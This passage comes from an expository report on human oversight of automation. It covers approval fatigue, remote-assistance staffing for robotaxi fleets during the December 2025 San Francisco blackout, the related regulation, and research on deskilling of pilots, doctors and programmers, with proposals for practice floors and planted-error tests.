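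This objection is a good reason to give people something to do, but not to keep the old prompts. The testers got worse as they approved more requests, so clicking "allow" 200 times a day gives people little useful practice. Reviewing plans and batches of finished work helps them follow what the agent is doing, though it may not preserve their ability to do the work themselves. After repeated blocks, the agent should pause and summarise what it was trying to do, what the reviewer blocked and what has already changed. If nobody answers, the blocked action should not run.

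## Staffing remote help for many machines

A software agent that waits for approval usually only delays its user, but a robotaxi that stops in a junction to wait for remote help can block an ambulance. Robotaxi companies employ people in distant offices to respond to their cars' requests for help. A small group can serve a large fleet as long as the cars need help at different times.

### Advice and remote driving

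*Remote assistance* is advice that a person gives from a distance to a machine that requests help. For example, a car at a dead traffic light may send a request with its camera images to a person, who advises whether it can safely cross. The car still steers and brakes itself. In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers, brakes and accelerates the car in real time.

Remote driving depends much more on a fast connection than helping a stopped car does. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the robotaxi company's median one-way delays as about 150 milliseconds for its American offices and 250 for those abroad. At 50 km/h, a car travels 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, so a remote driver abroad would see the road as it was 3.5 metres back, and the car would travel another 3.5 metres before a command to brake arrived. When the car is standing still, the half-second round trip matters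 far less than the time a person needs to look and decide.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. The agents give advice when a car sends a request, but do not watch the cars continuously, and the car can reject the advice. The 70 include a US-based team that deals with collisions and emergency services, so fewer than 70 may be free for ordinary questions. But some of the 3,000 cars are probably parked at any given moment.

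Waymo told a US senator that it had never used remote driving on the road. Some of its American staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph (3 km/h) to get out of a traffic lane, but they had done so only in training, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

### What the companies disclose

Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies the same questions and published the results in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. All seven refused to disclose how often people help their cars remotely. Without that number, nobody outside the companies can tell whether they have enough staff.

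Practice varies widely among companies. Tesla's staff can take control of a car and drive it remotely at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Only Waymo uses agents abroad. About half work in the Philippines and hold local driving licences. Typical one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, with worst cases of 333 at Zoox and 500 at May Mobility. Tesla and Aurora gave no figures. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no research that sets a delay limit for remote advice.

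All the companies also said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office doubts this, citing an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that relied on an agent's incorrect information and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The office wonders whether the agent lacked a US licence or saw an outdated picture.

One case can't show how often cars follow bad advice, but it does show why a designer should not rely on the car to catch it. A car can reject advice that contradicts something it has clearly detected, such as a wall ahead. Usually, though, it requests help because it can't reliably identify what its sensors detect, so it has little to check the answer against. The operators Bainbridge described had the same difficulty checking a machine's decisions.

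### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that they can go, and wait until someone answers. The company had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

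The timeline below combines Waymo's 2026 filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) and the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 p.m. | Some signals fail, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation where the blackout began and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
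| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number, and replies slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a stopped Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
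| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up efforts to park or recall the cars |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of stopped cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, nearly twice per car, in situations that the CPUC defines as needing outside help. In over 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to fetch the car in the rest, which would be up to 64 cases. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, also reports that more than 60 cars were moved by hand.

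Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that some of the cars it fetched were parked out of the way. The fleet also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the cars could clearly handle most of them. But the 96 per cent figure does not account for how long the stops lasted, so a car that drove on after 40 minutes counts the same as one that drove on after two. The city could not check the durations because Waymo treats its detailed records as confidential.

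City dispatchers also faced a queue on the telephone. They called Waymo's line for emergency services 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on it, mostly on hold. One person was on the line for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly. There had been a warning six months earlier, when dispatchers made five calls during another emergency and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response.

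The city counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, up from six the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved blocked public transport. The city says it cannot fully separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the blackout. Emergency calls were about 40 per cent above average, and most were unrelated to robotaxis.

Tesla (2026) told the CPUC that its own cars completed every ride that day. Those cars used driver assistance with a person at the wheel, so none had to wait while someone helped another car. This illustrates the advantage of having one person per car, but it is weak evidence of the quality of the automation.

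Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in questions from its cars about dead traffic signals. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of questions. A Waymo manager told the city in March 2026 that cars in such a region would not need to ask about dead signals.

### Why 70 agents can be plenty and far too few

The average number of agents busy at any time is

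agents busy = requests per minute × minutes per reply.

Waymo does not publish how often its cars request help or how long a reply takes, so these rates are assumptions. If all 3,000 cars are on the road, each requests help once an hour, and a reply takes one minute, then 50 requests arrive each minute and 50 of the 70 agents are busy on average. If the requests arrive at random, a standard queueing formula predicts that about one in 200 has to wait.

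Now suppose that 800 of the cars are in a city that loses power, and each of them asks every five minutes.

| | Ordinary hour | Blackout in one city |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a minute from the 800 cars | 13 | 160 |
| Requests a minute from the other 2,200 cars | 37 | 37 |
| Total requests a minute | 50 | 197 |
| Replies a minute from 70 agents | Up to 70 | 70 |
| Growth of the backlog | None | 127 a minute |

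The backlog grows at that rate only at first, because a car that is already waiting does not send another request. Even so, about 400 cars would be waiting after five minutes. If the agents answer requests in order of arrival, the wait settles at about 15 minutes. At any moment, about 600 of the 800 cars in the blacked-out city would then be stopped, along with about 430 cars in places where the lights still work.

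Average load doesn't show this surge. If the blackout lasts an hour, demand over the whole day averages 56 requests a minute, which 70 agents could apparently handle easily. Over a year, the blackout barely changes the average. A company should instead estimate how many cars could need help in the same few minutes because of a shared cause. Possible causes include a blackout, a flood, a large street festival or a faulty software update. Police blamed the mass stoppage in Wuhan on a system failure.

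### Reducing the need for help

Without more staff, the 70 agents could keep up with the blackout in the example only if cars in the affected city sent no more than 33 requests a minute. Those cars would have to settle about four in five of their questions themselves. Waymo has taken this approach, which is probably the most effective one because it works as well for 8,000 cars as for 800.

Dropping a type of question also removes a check. Before doing so, a company should look at how often agents answered "no" and what would have happened if the car had gone ahead. If agents almost always said yes, the question may have added little except delay, but even a rare "no" can matter if it prevented a crash.

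Hiring for the peak would take about 200 agents, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. A regional surge plan is cheaper and could reserve 40 agents for the other cities. This would free nearly all of the 430 cars stuck there, but the wait in the blacked-out city would rise from 15 to about 22 minutes. Within that city, agents could answer the cars that block a junction or a fire station before those waiting at the kerb.

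A surge plan has to start very quickly. In San Francisco, service was suspended about 55 minutes after requests surged. An automatic alert could shorten this delay to a minute or two, but staff called in from home would still arrive too late for the worst of the backlog. Suspending service also does not remove the demand at once, because cars returning to a depot may have to cross more dark junctions. This may partly explain why reports to the city peaked after the suspension.

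### Clearing the road

Some cars will still get no answer and need a way to get out of traffic. Several companies told Markey's office that a car that cannot reach an agent in time will seek a minimal risk condition, typically at the side of the road. In San Francisco, the connection often worked but nobody was free to answer. A car should treat a late reply like a lost connection, for example by pulling over if nobody responds within 30 seconds.

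Pulling over is difficult if the car is already at the front of the queue at a junction where the signals are out, since it may have to cross the junction to reach a free kerb, and crossing is the decision it needs help with. The car should request help earlier, while it still has room to pull over, or choose a route that avoids the failed signals. Waymo's 2 mph prompt could move a car out of a lane, but it takes up an agent for each car, so it would be of little use when hundreds of cars need help.

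If a car cannot move by itself, someone has to go to it. If 64 cars needed fetching and each took a technician half an hour, including travel through the traffic jam, the work would total 32 hours. Clearing the streets within two hours would take 16 technicians who were already nearby. In the case of the delayed ambulance, city staff first called Waymo at 5:28 p.m. and at 5:55 were still asking when its field team would arrive.

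Firefighters and police officers can often move a car sooner because they are already there. The city counted at least four times they did so during the blackout, while Waymo knew of two. This is useful as a last resort, but relying on it is a poor plan because it takes responders away from the fire or patient they came for.

### Staffing ratios and limits on delay

A law could require a minimum number of agents per car. An early version of California's Senate Bill 1246 would have required one for every five passenger cars, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's analysis, *SB 1246* (2026). A fleet of 3,000 cars would have needed 600 agents. China long required roughly one for every three vehicles but has since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress.

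The committee's analysis cites a study by Bogg and Birrell, who found that people supervised five to seven automated vehicles best and could cope with nine for a short time. With only three, they tended to interfere too much and mistook normal driving for a problem. But the people in the study watched their vehicles continuously, and Waymo's agents do not. The right ratio for agents who only answer questions depends on how often the cars ask:

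cars per agent = minutes between a car's requests ÷ minutes per reply.

An agent who takes one minute per reply can serve at most 60 cars that each ask once an hour, but only five that each ask every five minutes. One agent for every five cars would therefore be just about enough for the blackout in the example, even if it spread to every city. But on an ordinary day, 550 of the 600 agents would have nothing to do. A fixed ratio would also not reward companies for building cars that need less help.

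A limit on network delay would not have helped in San Francisco, though it makes sense for remote driving. The cars there stood still for two minutes or more, at least 480 times Waymo's longer median delay. A limit on the time from a car's request to a person's answer, measured during the busiest minutes, would address the problem much more directly. Waymo opposes a required response time for passenger support, a related service, saying that staffing needs will change as the fleet grows and the cars handle more on their own.

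### The rules in late 2026

California has gone furthest in regulating remote help for driverless cars. Since July 2026, companies there have had to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and tell their cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's message. Rules adopted in April 2026 also let the Department of Motor Vehicles limit the size of a company's fleet. Previously, it could only suspend or revoke the company's permit.

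The same rules require companies to report immobilised cars and whether several stopped at once. But a car counts as immobilised only if somebody has to fetch or drive it, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). More than 96 per cent of the stops in San Francisco would not have qualified, so the CPUC's count of stops over two minutes better measures whether a company has enough agents.

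California's governor signed Senate Bill 1246 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2028. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), contains no staffing ratio. It includes these duties:

- **Remote staff.** The company must have enough people to respond immediately whenever a car or an official needs their help, and enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous sessions it has identified in its own planning.
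- **Local technicians.** The company must send one immediately when a car blocks traffic or an emergency official asks. Until now, companies had no duty to send anyone, according to Conklin (2026), in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, an article by a supporter of the bill.
- **Fleet failures.** If a shared fault stops many cars, the company must tell the affected cities where they are.
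- **Location.** Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. The law does not require this of people who only give advice.

The law sensibly requires companies to plan for peak demand and lets them choose between hiring more people and building cars that need less help. How well this works depends heavily on how honestly a company estimates its peak. Companies are also excused from responding immediately when a wider telecommunications failure cuts off the car, which could easily happen in an earthquake, so the car still needs a way to clear the road alone. Cities can seek fines of up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs an emergency for more than 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician. These fines do not apply when a company is slow to answer its cars, although it must certify that it meets its staffing duties before the state renews or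 expands its permit.

San Francisco asked the CPUC to make disaster planning an early priority, with plans that grow with the fleet and joint exercises with the city. The CPUC's proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026), from September, instead covers topics such as exemptions, permits and airports. Texas is introducing licences and mandatory emergency response plans after robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

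The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Senator Markey has asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate the companies' practices and is working on legislation. Meanwhile, federal regulators have allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis without steering wheels over two years, according to *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (Funk, 2026). A firefighter cannot get in and drive one of these cars away. California's new law requires that remote staff be able to put such a car in neutral or move it as an official directs, so the firefighter will depend on someone answering the call.

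## Keeping people able to work without the automation

A company may have enough people on call, but they may have forgotten how to do the job. *Deskilling* happens when people lose a skill because automation has removed their chances to use it. Since Bainbridge warned of it, researchers have tested pilots, doctors and programmers, and found that how much people lose depends heavily on the skill. A designer should therefore first work out which skills people would need if the automation failed.

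### What pilots forget

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. All had learned to fly on basic instruments early in their careers, but only two still practised this even occasionally with both the autopilot and the flight director's guidance bars off.

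The pilots' hand-flying was still fairly good. During the descent towards the airport, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude 10 per cent of the time when flying by hand and 2 per cent on autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant. They had more trouble in the busy minutes after abandoning a landing, when they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two manual conditions.

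The pilots did much worse at the thinking that manual flight requires. Without the navigation computer, a pilot has to keep track of the aircraft's position, consult the chart and prepare the next step. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the approach, six did not fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no such errors. Nearly all could still tune the radio equipment, but they had stopped checking where they were and what came next.

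The researchers also disabled the warning system and made three instruments fail. Almost every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but many did not find out what. When the altimeter lagged, five pilots did not compare it with the other altimeters, and all five left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading failed, 15 of the 16 triggered the stall warning, and half triggered it at least four times. Pilots who had practised handling puzzling instrument readings in training did no better, possibly because the training covered only a few familiar failures.

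Pilots whose thoughts drifted from the flight more often also made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots can keep their skills by actively following what the automation does. That is plausible, but a correlation among 16 pilots is weak evidence for it. The researchers also had no earlier test of the same pilots, so they could not tell how much skill each had lost.

A 1971 experiment, which Casner and colleagues describe, tested the same pilots after training and again after four months in which they were not allowed to fly. Their hand-eye skills held up well if they had learned them thoroughly, but they became significantly worse at recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations. American rules reflect this difference. Pilots can go almost two years without flying and still be allowed to fly alone in good visibility,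 but after six months they are no longer allowed to fly on instruments.

Hand-flying does eventually suffer without practice. In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precision approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience or time since flight school. This does not necessarily conflict with the NASA results, because a pilot can become noticeably less precise without straying by 300 feet. Long-haul and short-haul pilots may also differ in other ways, so practice may not explain the whole gap.

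These studies suggest that a few landings a month will not keep a pilot good at diagnosing faults, but they do not establish a general rate of forgetting.

### Doctors on days without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen as the camera passes.

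*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before four Polish centres introduced it with those done in the three months after. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the system.

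The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or large.

The AI may not have caused all of the fall in detection. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which lowers detection, but more of them were men, which raises it. The fall remained after the researchers allowed for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the season, other changes over time and differences between patients could still explain it. The researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination.

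Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and it would be surprising if they lost much of their skill in three months. They may instead have got used to waiting for the marks on the screen. An earlier eye-tracking study found that doctors' eyes travel less when they use AI.

In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable explanation called "skill reallocation". Doctors who trust the AI to spot growths may spend more of their attention on exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding what to do about a growth. The study did not test this explanation. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may have missed mostly less dangerous growths. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their work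 as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

A larger Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
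|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Second test without AI | On AI-free days, while they used AI on other days | After the AI had gone |
| What counted as a find | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Experienced doctors, before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | 28.3% and 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors, before and after | Not included | 31.9% and 36.3% |

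None of the before-and-after changes in Norway was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone.

The difference may have other causes. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced ones gained up to two years of practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial also did not count polyps under 5 mm. A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues (2026) likewise found that detection without AI did not decline, but the study lasted three years, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss there too.

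The Polish result is more relevant to a designer, even if the loss is temporary, because an outage comes while people are still used to the AI, as the Polish doctors were. Recovering their old habits some months later would not help the patients they examine on the day the system fails.

### People who never learn the skill

The pilots in the NASA simulator had learned to fly by hand before they relied on automation. Casner and colleagues warn that the study's results may no longer hold if airlines reduce that early training. Many people now start using AI while they are still learning their jobs.

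*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which programmers used AI to learn an unfamiliar software library. On average they gained little speed, and afterwards they were worse at reading and debugging code on their own, which are skills a programmer needs to check an AI's work. The results depended on how people used the AI. The experiment only covered learning one library, so it cannot show how programmers fare after years of working this way.

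Singh and colleagues also cite a study of high school students who used an AI tutor without safeguards. The students solved more problems while they had the tutor, but after the researchers took it away, they scored lower than classmates who had never used it. Good results during training can therefore hide a failure to learn the skill.

An employer can require new staff to handle a minimum number of cases before they can use AI, or to write down their own judgement before they see the AI's. Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before using AI. Such rules matter more for beginners than for experienced staff, because beginners have not yet learned the skills that a refresher course would restore.

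### Practice floors

A *practice floor* is the minimum amount of unaided work a person must do to stay qualified. Nuclear power and aviation have had practice floors for years. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes two American examples.

**Reactor operators** must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter to keep an active licence. That is 56 or 60 hours, a little over a tenth of full-time work. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours of shift duties under supervision before they can work alone again. All operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

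**Airline pilots** must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

The nuclear rules are a better model for other industries than the pilot rules because they combine regular work, a test and a supervised return. An operator can complete seven shifts without handling a fault, so the shifts mainly keep the operator familiar with the plant. The annual test and the simulator have to cover fault handling. Three takeoffs and landings maintain a pilot's manual skills but do little for navigation and fault-finding, which pilots forget sooner.

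Organizations that set a minimum amount of manual practice also need to record whether people meet it. In 2013, the FAA encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency had no process to ensure that pilots stayed proficient and was poorly equipped to determine how often they flew by hand. Without that information, nobody could tell whether the advice had worked.

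Gan and Gan suggest that people who check an AI's work handle a minimum number of cases without the AI, take a regular unaided test, and work under supervision if they fall below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the share of errors that people must be able to catch, because hours of practice do not guarantee a particular level of skill.

### Manual work, simulators and rotation

**Manual work on the job** lets people practise on the real process where the consequences of mistakes are minor enough to allow it. The employer also has to make sure that nobody is penalised for practising. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), an article in the aviation training press, reports that pilots avoid hand-flying because they fear triggering alerts in the systems that monitor flight data. An airline could let pilots declare a practice approach beforehand, then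 review any resulting alerts without blaming them.

The practice must also remove the help that replaces the skill people need to keep. Casner and colleagues think steering by the flight director's bars probably does not keep a pilot's instrument scanning sharp, because the computer still decides what to do. A programmer who types the code but lets an AI plan it has much the same problem.

**Simulators** can present rare and dangerous failures, including several in a row. In medical training, simulation with deliberate practice has taught specific skills better than traditional clinical teaching. Simple computer-based simulators may be enough to maintain navigation and diagnosis skills, which makes frequent practice more affordable. The failures have to vary, or people will learn to recognise the exercise. Most of the pilots in the survey Halldale reports said simulator training alone was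 not enough.

**Rotation** moves people between jobs with different amounts of automation. Haslbeck and Hoermann recommend that long-haul pilots also fly short routes, or switch between the two more often. This provides real practice without adding manual work to the automated job. Rotation stops working once every job in it is automated, so a company that depends on it has to keep at least one job manual.

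A reasonable programme would use manual work for the skills needed every week and simulators for fault-finding and emergencies. Rotation suits people whose own job offers no safe way to practise. Asking people to follow the automation more attentively requires almost no resources, but Casner and colleagues doubt how well they can sustain that attention when the system seldom fails.

### Why a better checker can leave weaker people

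Some deskilling results from neglect, but an organisation can also choose it for good reasons. Gan and Gan model an organisation in which people and an automated checker look for the same kind of error. For example, engineers and an analysis program might both review changes to a company's software. In the model, the evidence from each source adds up:

total evidence = what an untrained person can see + what skill adds + what the checker adds.

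More evidence helps catch more errors, but each extra unit adds less once there is plenty. Skill costs money to maintain and falls by 15 per cent each period without practice or training. The organisation pays for every error it misses and chooses the amount of practice that minimises its total expected cost. The table compares the weakest and strongest of the model's three checkers after a long time without an outage.

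| | Weaker checker | Stronger checker |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the checker | 2.25 | 16 |
| Evidence from the skill that the organisation keeps | 5.12 | 0.48 |
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| After 1 period without it | 75.6% | 36.2% |
| After 5 periods | 77.1% | 62.6% |
| After 10 periods | 77.8% | 71.5% |

All these figures are simulated. Gan and Gan chose the inputs for illustration and did not measure them in a real organisation.

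The formula shows why the organisation lets the skill lapse. With the weaker checker, untrained people would catch about 47 per cent of errors, and the 5.12 units of skill in the table raise this to 87 per cent. With the stronger checker, untrained people would already catch 99.1 per cent, and the same amount of skill would raise this only to 99.9 per cent. The organisation has much less reason to pay for skill that catches fewer than one extra error in every 100 than for skill that catches another 40.

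When the stronger checker fails, the organisation loses almost all its evidence at once. It starts rebuilding skill immediately and has nearly caught up after ten periods, so the danger is greatest at the beginning of an outage.

The organisation in the model takes all this into account. Over the long run, it misses 8.8 per cent of errors with the stronger checker and 15.0 per cent with the weaker one, even though the checker is unavailable a fifth of the time. During outages, however, it misses 41.3 per cent with the stronger checker and 23.0 per cent with the weaker one. The stronger checker is a good choice if errors during outages do no more harm than other errors, but it may be a bad one if outages coincide with unfamiliar work or if an attacker can wait for an outage.

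The result assumes that the checker can substitute for people, but some tools make expert judgement more valuable. Cheap training might also replace the lost practice. The studies of pilots and doctors are consistent with the model but do not show that this mechanism caused the losses they measured.

### How large the reserve must be

Organisations often plan to retrain people once the automation has failed. Retraining takes time, so existing staff must already have enough skill to work without the automation until the retraining takes effect.

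Suppose the organisation needs a skill level of 1 throughout an outage, loses 10 per cent of its skill per period, and has to wait four periods before new training counts. If it starts at exactly 1, it has 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 in the next three periods, so it falls short in all of them. To have 1 left in the fourth period, it must start with

1 ÷ (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 1.372.

There are only three losses because the first period begins before any skill has faded. In general,

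starting reserve = requirement ÷ (share of skill kept each period)^(periods before training counts − 1).

If training took eight periods to produce qualified people, the reserve would need to be about 2.1 times the requirement. The 10 per cent loss is hypothetical, and a real organisation would have to measure its own. The reserve could be smaller if trainees were about to qualify or if manual work during the outage kept people in practice.

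The factor of 1.372 applies to skill on the model's scale, so it does not mean hiring 37 per cent more people. If reviewers must still catch 50 per cent of errors in the fourth period while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of sound work, then on the model's scale they would have to catch about 60 per cent when the outage starts.

### Measuring the reserve with planted errors

People cannot reliably judge how well they would work without the automation. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 airline pilots rated their instrument flying highly but flew five basic manoeuvres below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate.

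Gan and Gan propose a more objective test. The organisation takes cases that experts have already checked, plants known errors in some of them, and asks staff to review the whole set with the checker off. It counts both the errors they catch and the sound cases they wrongly flag, because someone who rejected every case would catch every error.

The two results combine into *d-prime*, a standard measure of how well people can tell faulty cases from sound ones:

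d-prime = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound cases flagged),

where z converts a percentage into a distance on the normal curve. The square of d-prime measures evidence on the scale used in the model.

Suppose reviewers catch 50 of 100 planted errors and wrongly flag 5 of 100 sound cases. Their d-prime, which measures how well they tell errors from sound cases, is 0 + 1.645, and its square is 2.71. If people without the special training have a squared d-prime of 0.25, the reviewers' skill adds 2.46. To catch 90 per cent of errors with the same share of false alarms, their skill would have to add 8.31, about 3.4 times as much. With this test, the organisation would find this serious gap before an outage.

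A test of this size can reveal a large gap but not a small decline. The standard error of the squared score is about 0.8, while a 15 per cent loss of skill lowers that score by only 0.37. To estimate how quickly skill fades, the organisation needs more cases, longer intervals between tests, or results pooled across many people. It also needs new cases each time, or people will remember the answers.

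The same cases can reveal two other problems. If people score much lower with the checker on than their skill and its evidence should produce together, they may be deferring to it when it is wrong, which is *automation bias*, or they may just be detecting the same things it does. If the checker's score falls on recent cases, it may be failing silently, perhaps because the work has changed since someone last validated the checker.

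Planted errors measure only whether people can find the kinds of errors someone thought to plant, so they should resemble the errors people would have to catch during an outage. If the checker is most likely to fail on unfamiliar work, a test full of familiar cases will make the reserve look larger than it is. The test also doesn't measure whether people would decide in time, which should be measured in a drill of the whole system.

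### Who pays for practice

Suppose an employee handles 20 cases an hour with AI and five without it. If they practise working by hand for two hours of a 40-hour week, they complete 770 cases instead of 800, a loss of almost 4 per cent. The loss grows as the AI gets faster, but it can never exceed 5 per cent, because practice takes up only 5 per cent of the week.

Gan and Gan use a simulation to estimate the cost of a skill floor, which requires an organisation to keep enough skill to catch at least half the errors during any outage. The floor adds no cost with the two less powerful checkers, because the organisation already keeps that much skill. With the strongest checker, it adds about 15 per cent to the combined cost of errors and upkeep, but the total is still about a third lower than with the middle checker.

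An organisation has less reason to pay for maintaining its staff's skills when others suffer from its mistakes. In the same simulation with the middle checker, an organisation that bears only 30 per cent of the harm keeps less than a quarter as much skill, and catches 23 per cent of errors when the checker fails instead of 50 per cent. A hospital's patients or an airline's passengers would bear much of the rest of the harm, which is a good argument for regulation or stricter liability.

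Employees can also take their skill to a competitor. Singh and colleagues model firms that decide how much to involve workers in tasks that AI usually does better. Involving workers lowers output now but preserves their skill for when the AI fails. If workers cannot leave, the firm involves its least skilled workers most, because they have the most to learn and cost the least to bring up to a useful level. It does not train anyone beyond that level.

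If workers can leave, a job that builds skill also helps to attract them. Near the end of the model's time period, firms may then involve their more skilled workers most, because those workers gain the most from extra skill and involving them reduces output the least. This could leave a company with experts and many other people who cannot take over. When workers care little about what a job will teach them, firms do less to build skill than they would if nobody could leave.

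A firm can also benefit from skill that a competitor has paid for. In one of the paper's examples, one of two identical firms involves its workers fully and earns 7.465 per worker, while the other does not involve them at all and earns 7.732. Requiring a minimum amount of practice across the industry would reduce this advantage because every firm would have to pay for it. The nuclear and airline rules set such a minimum.

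The model also shows why a more reliable AI can make skill harder to keep. To keep a worker's skill from declining, the firm has to involve the worker in at least this share of the work:

erosion rate ÷ (learning rate × chance that the AI fails + erosion rate).

In one of the paper's examples, the erosion rate is 0.3 and the learning rate is 0.5. If the AI fails 45 per cent of the time, the worker must take part in 57 per cent of the work. If it fails 5 per cent of the time, the worker's required share rises to 92 per cent, because failures then provide little practice. These percentages come from assumed rates, and Singh and colleagues do not test the model on real firms. The model is much more useful for identifying who has a reason to pay than for setting a training budget.

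### Letting some skills go

Maintaining every skill that automation replaces would waste effort. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI in medicine to calculators and autopilot, and argue that hospitals should decide deliberately which tasks to hand over. In their view, losing practice at a task becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve what people need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular periods with the AI off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it.

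An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025) summed up one side of the argument as "who cares if more cancer is identified". The expert added that the other side might reply that a biased AI could make mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervised it.

The first argument can be strong when the AI is nearly always available. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors have AI in 95 of every 100 examinations, and their detection rate in the other five is 6 points lower than it used to be, average detection still rises by about 7.4 points. The trials may exaggerate the benefit, because the doctors who worked without AI for comparison may have been deskilled too. If they had lost the same 6 points, AI would add only 2.1 points to what doctors could originally do, and the average gain would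 shrink to about 1.7. Several studies of ordinary practice found no benefit from AI, and without a benefit nothing would offset the loss.

The objection about supervision also remains despite the average, because a doctor who cannot find growths without AI will have trouble noticing that the AI has begun to miss them. A hospital could let most of its doctors lose some unaided skill if it kept a smaller group in practice to test the AI regularly and investigate changes in its results.

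An organisation can reasonably stop maintaining a skill if the work can wait until the automation returns, an independent system can take over, or qualified people can arrive from elsewhere in time. It should also be confident that nobody needs the skill to judge whether the automation is working. A clinic that can postpone routine colonoscopies for a day may not need every doctor to perform them well without AI. An airline, however, needs its pilots to be able to recognise a failed airspeed sensor, because they have to deal with it in flight.

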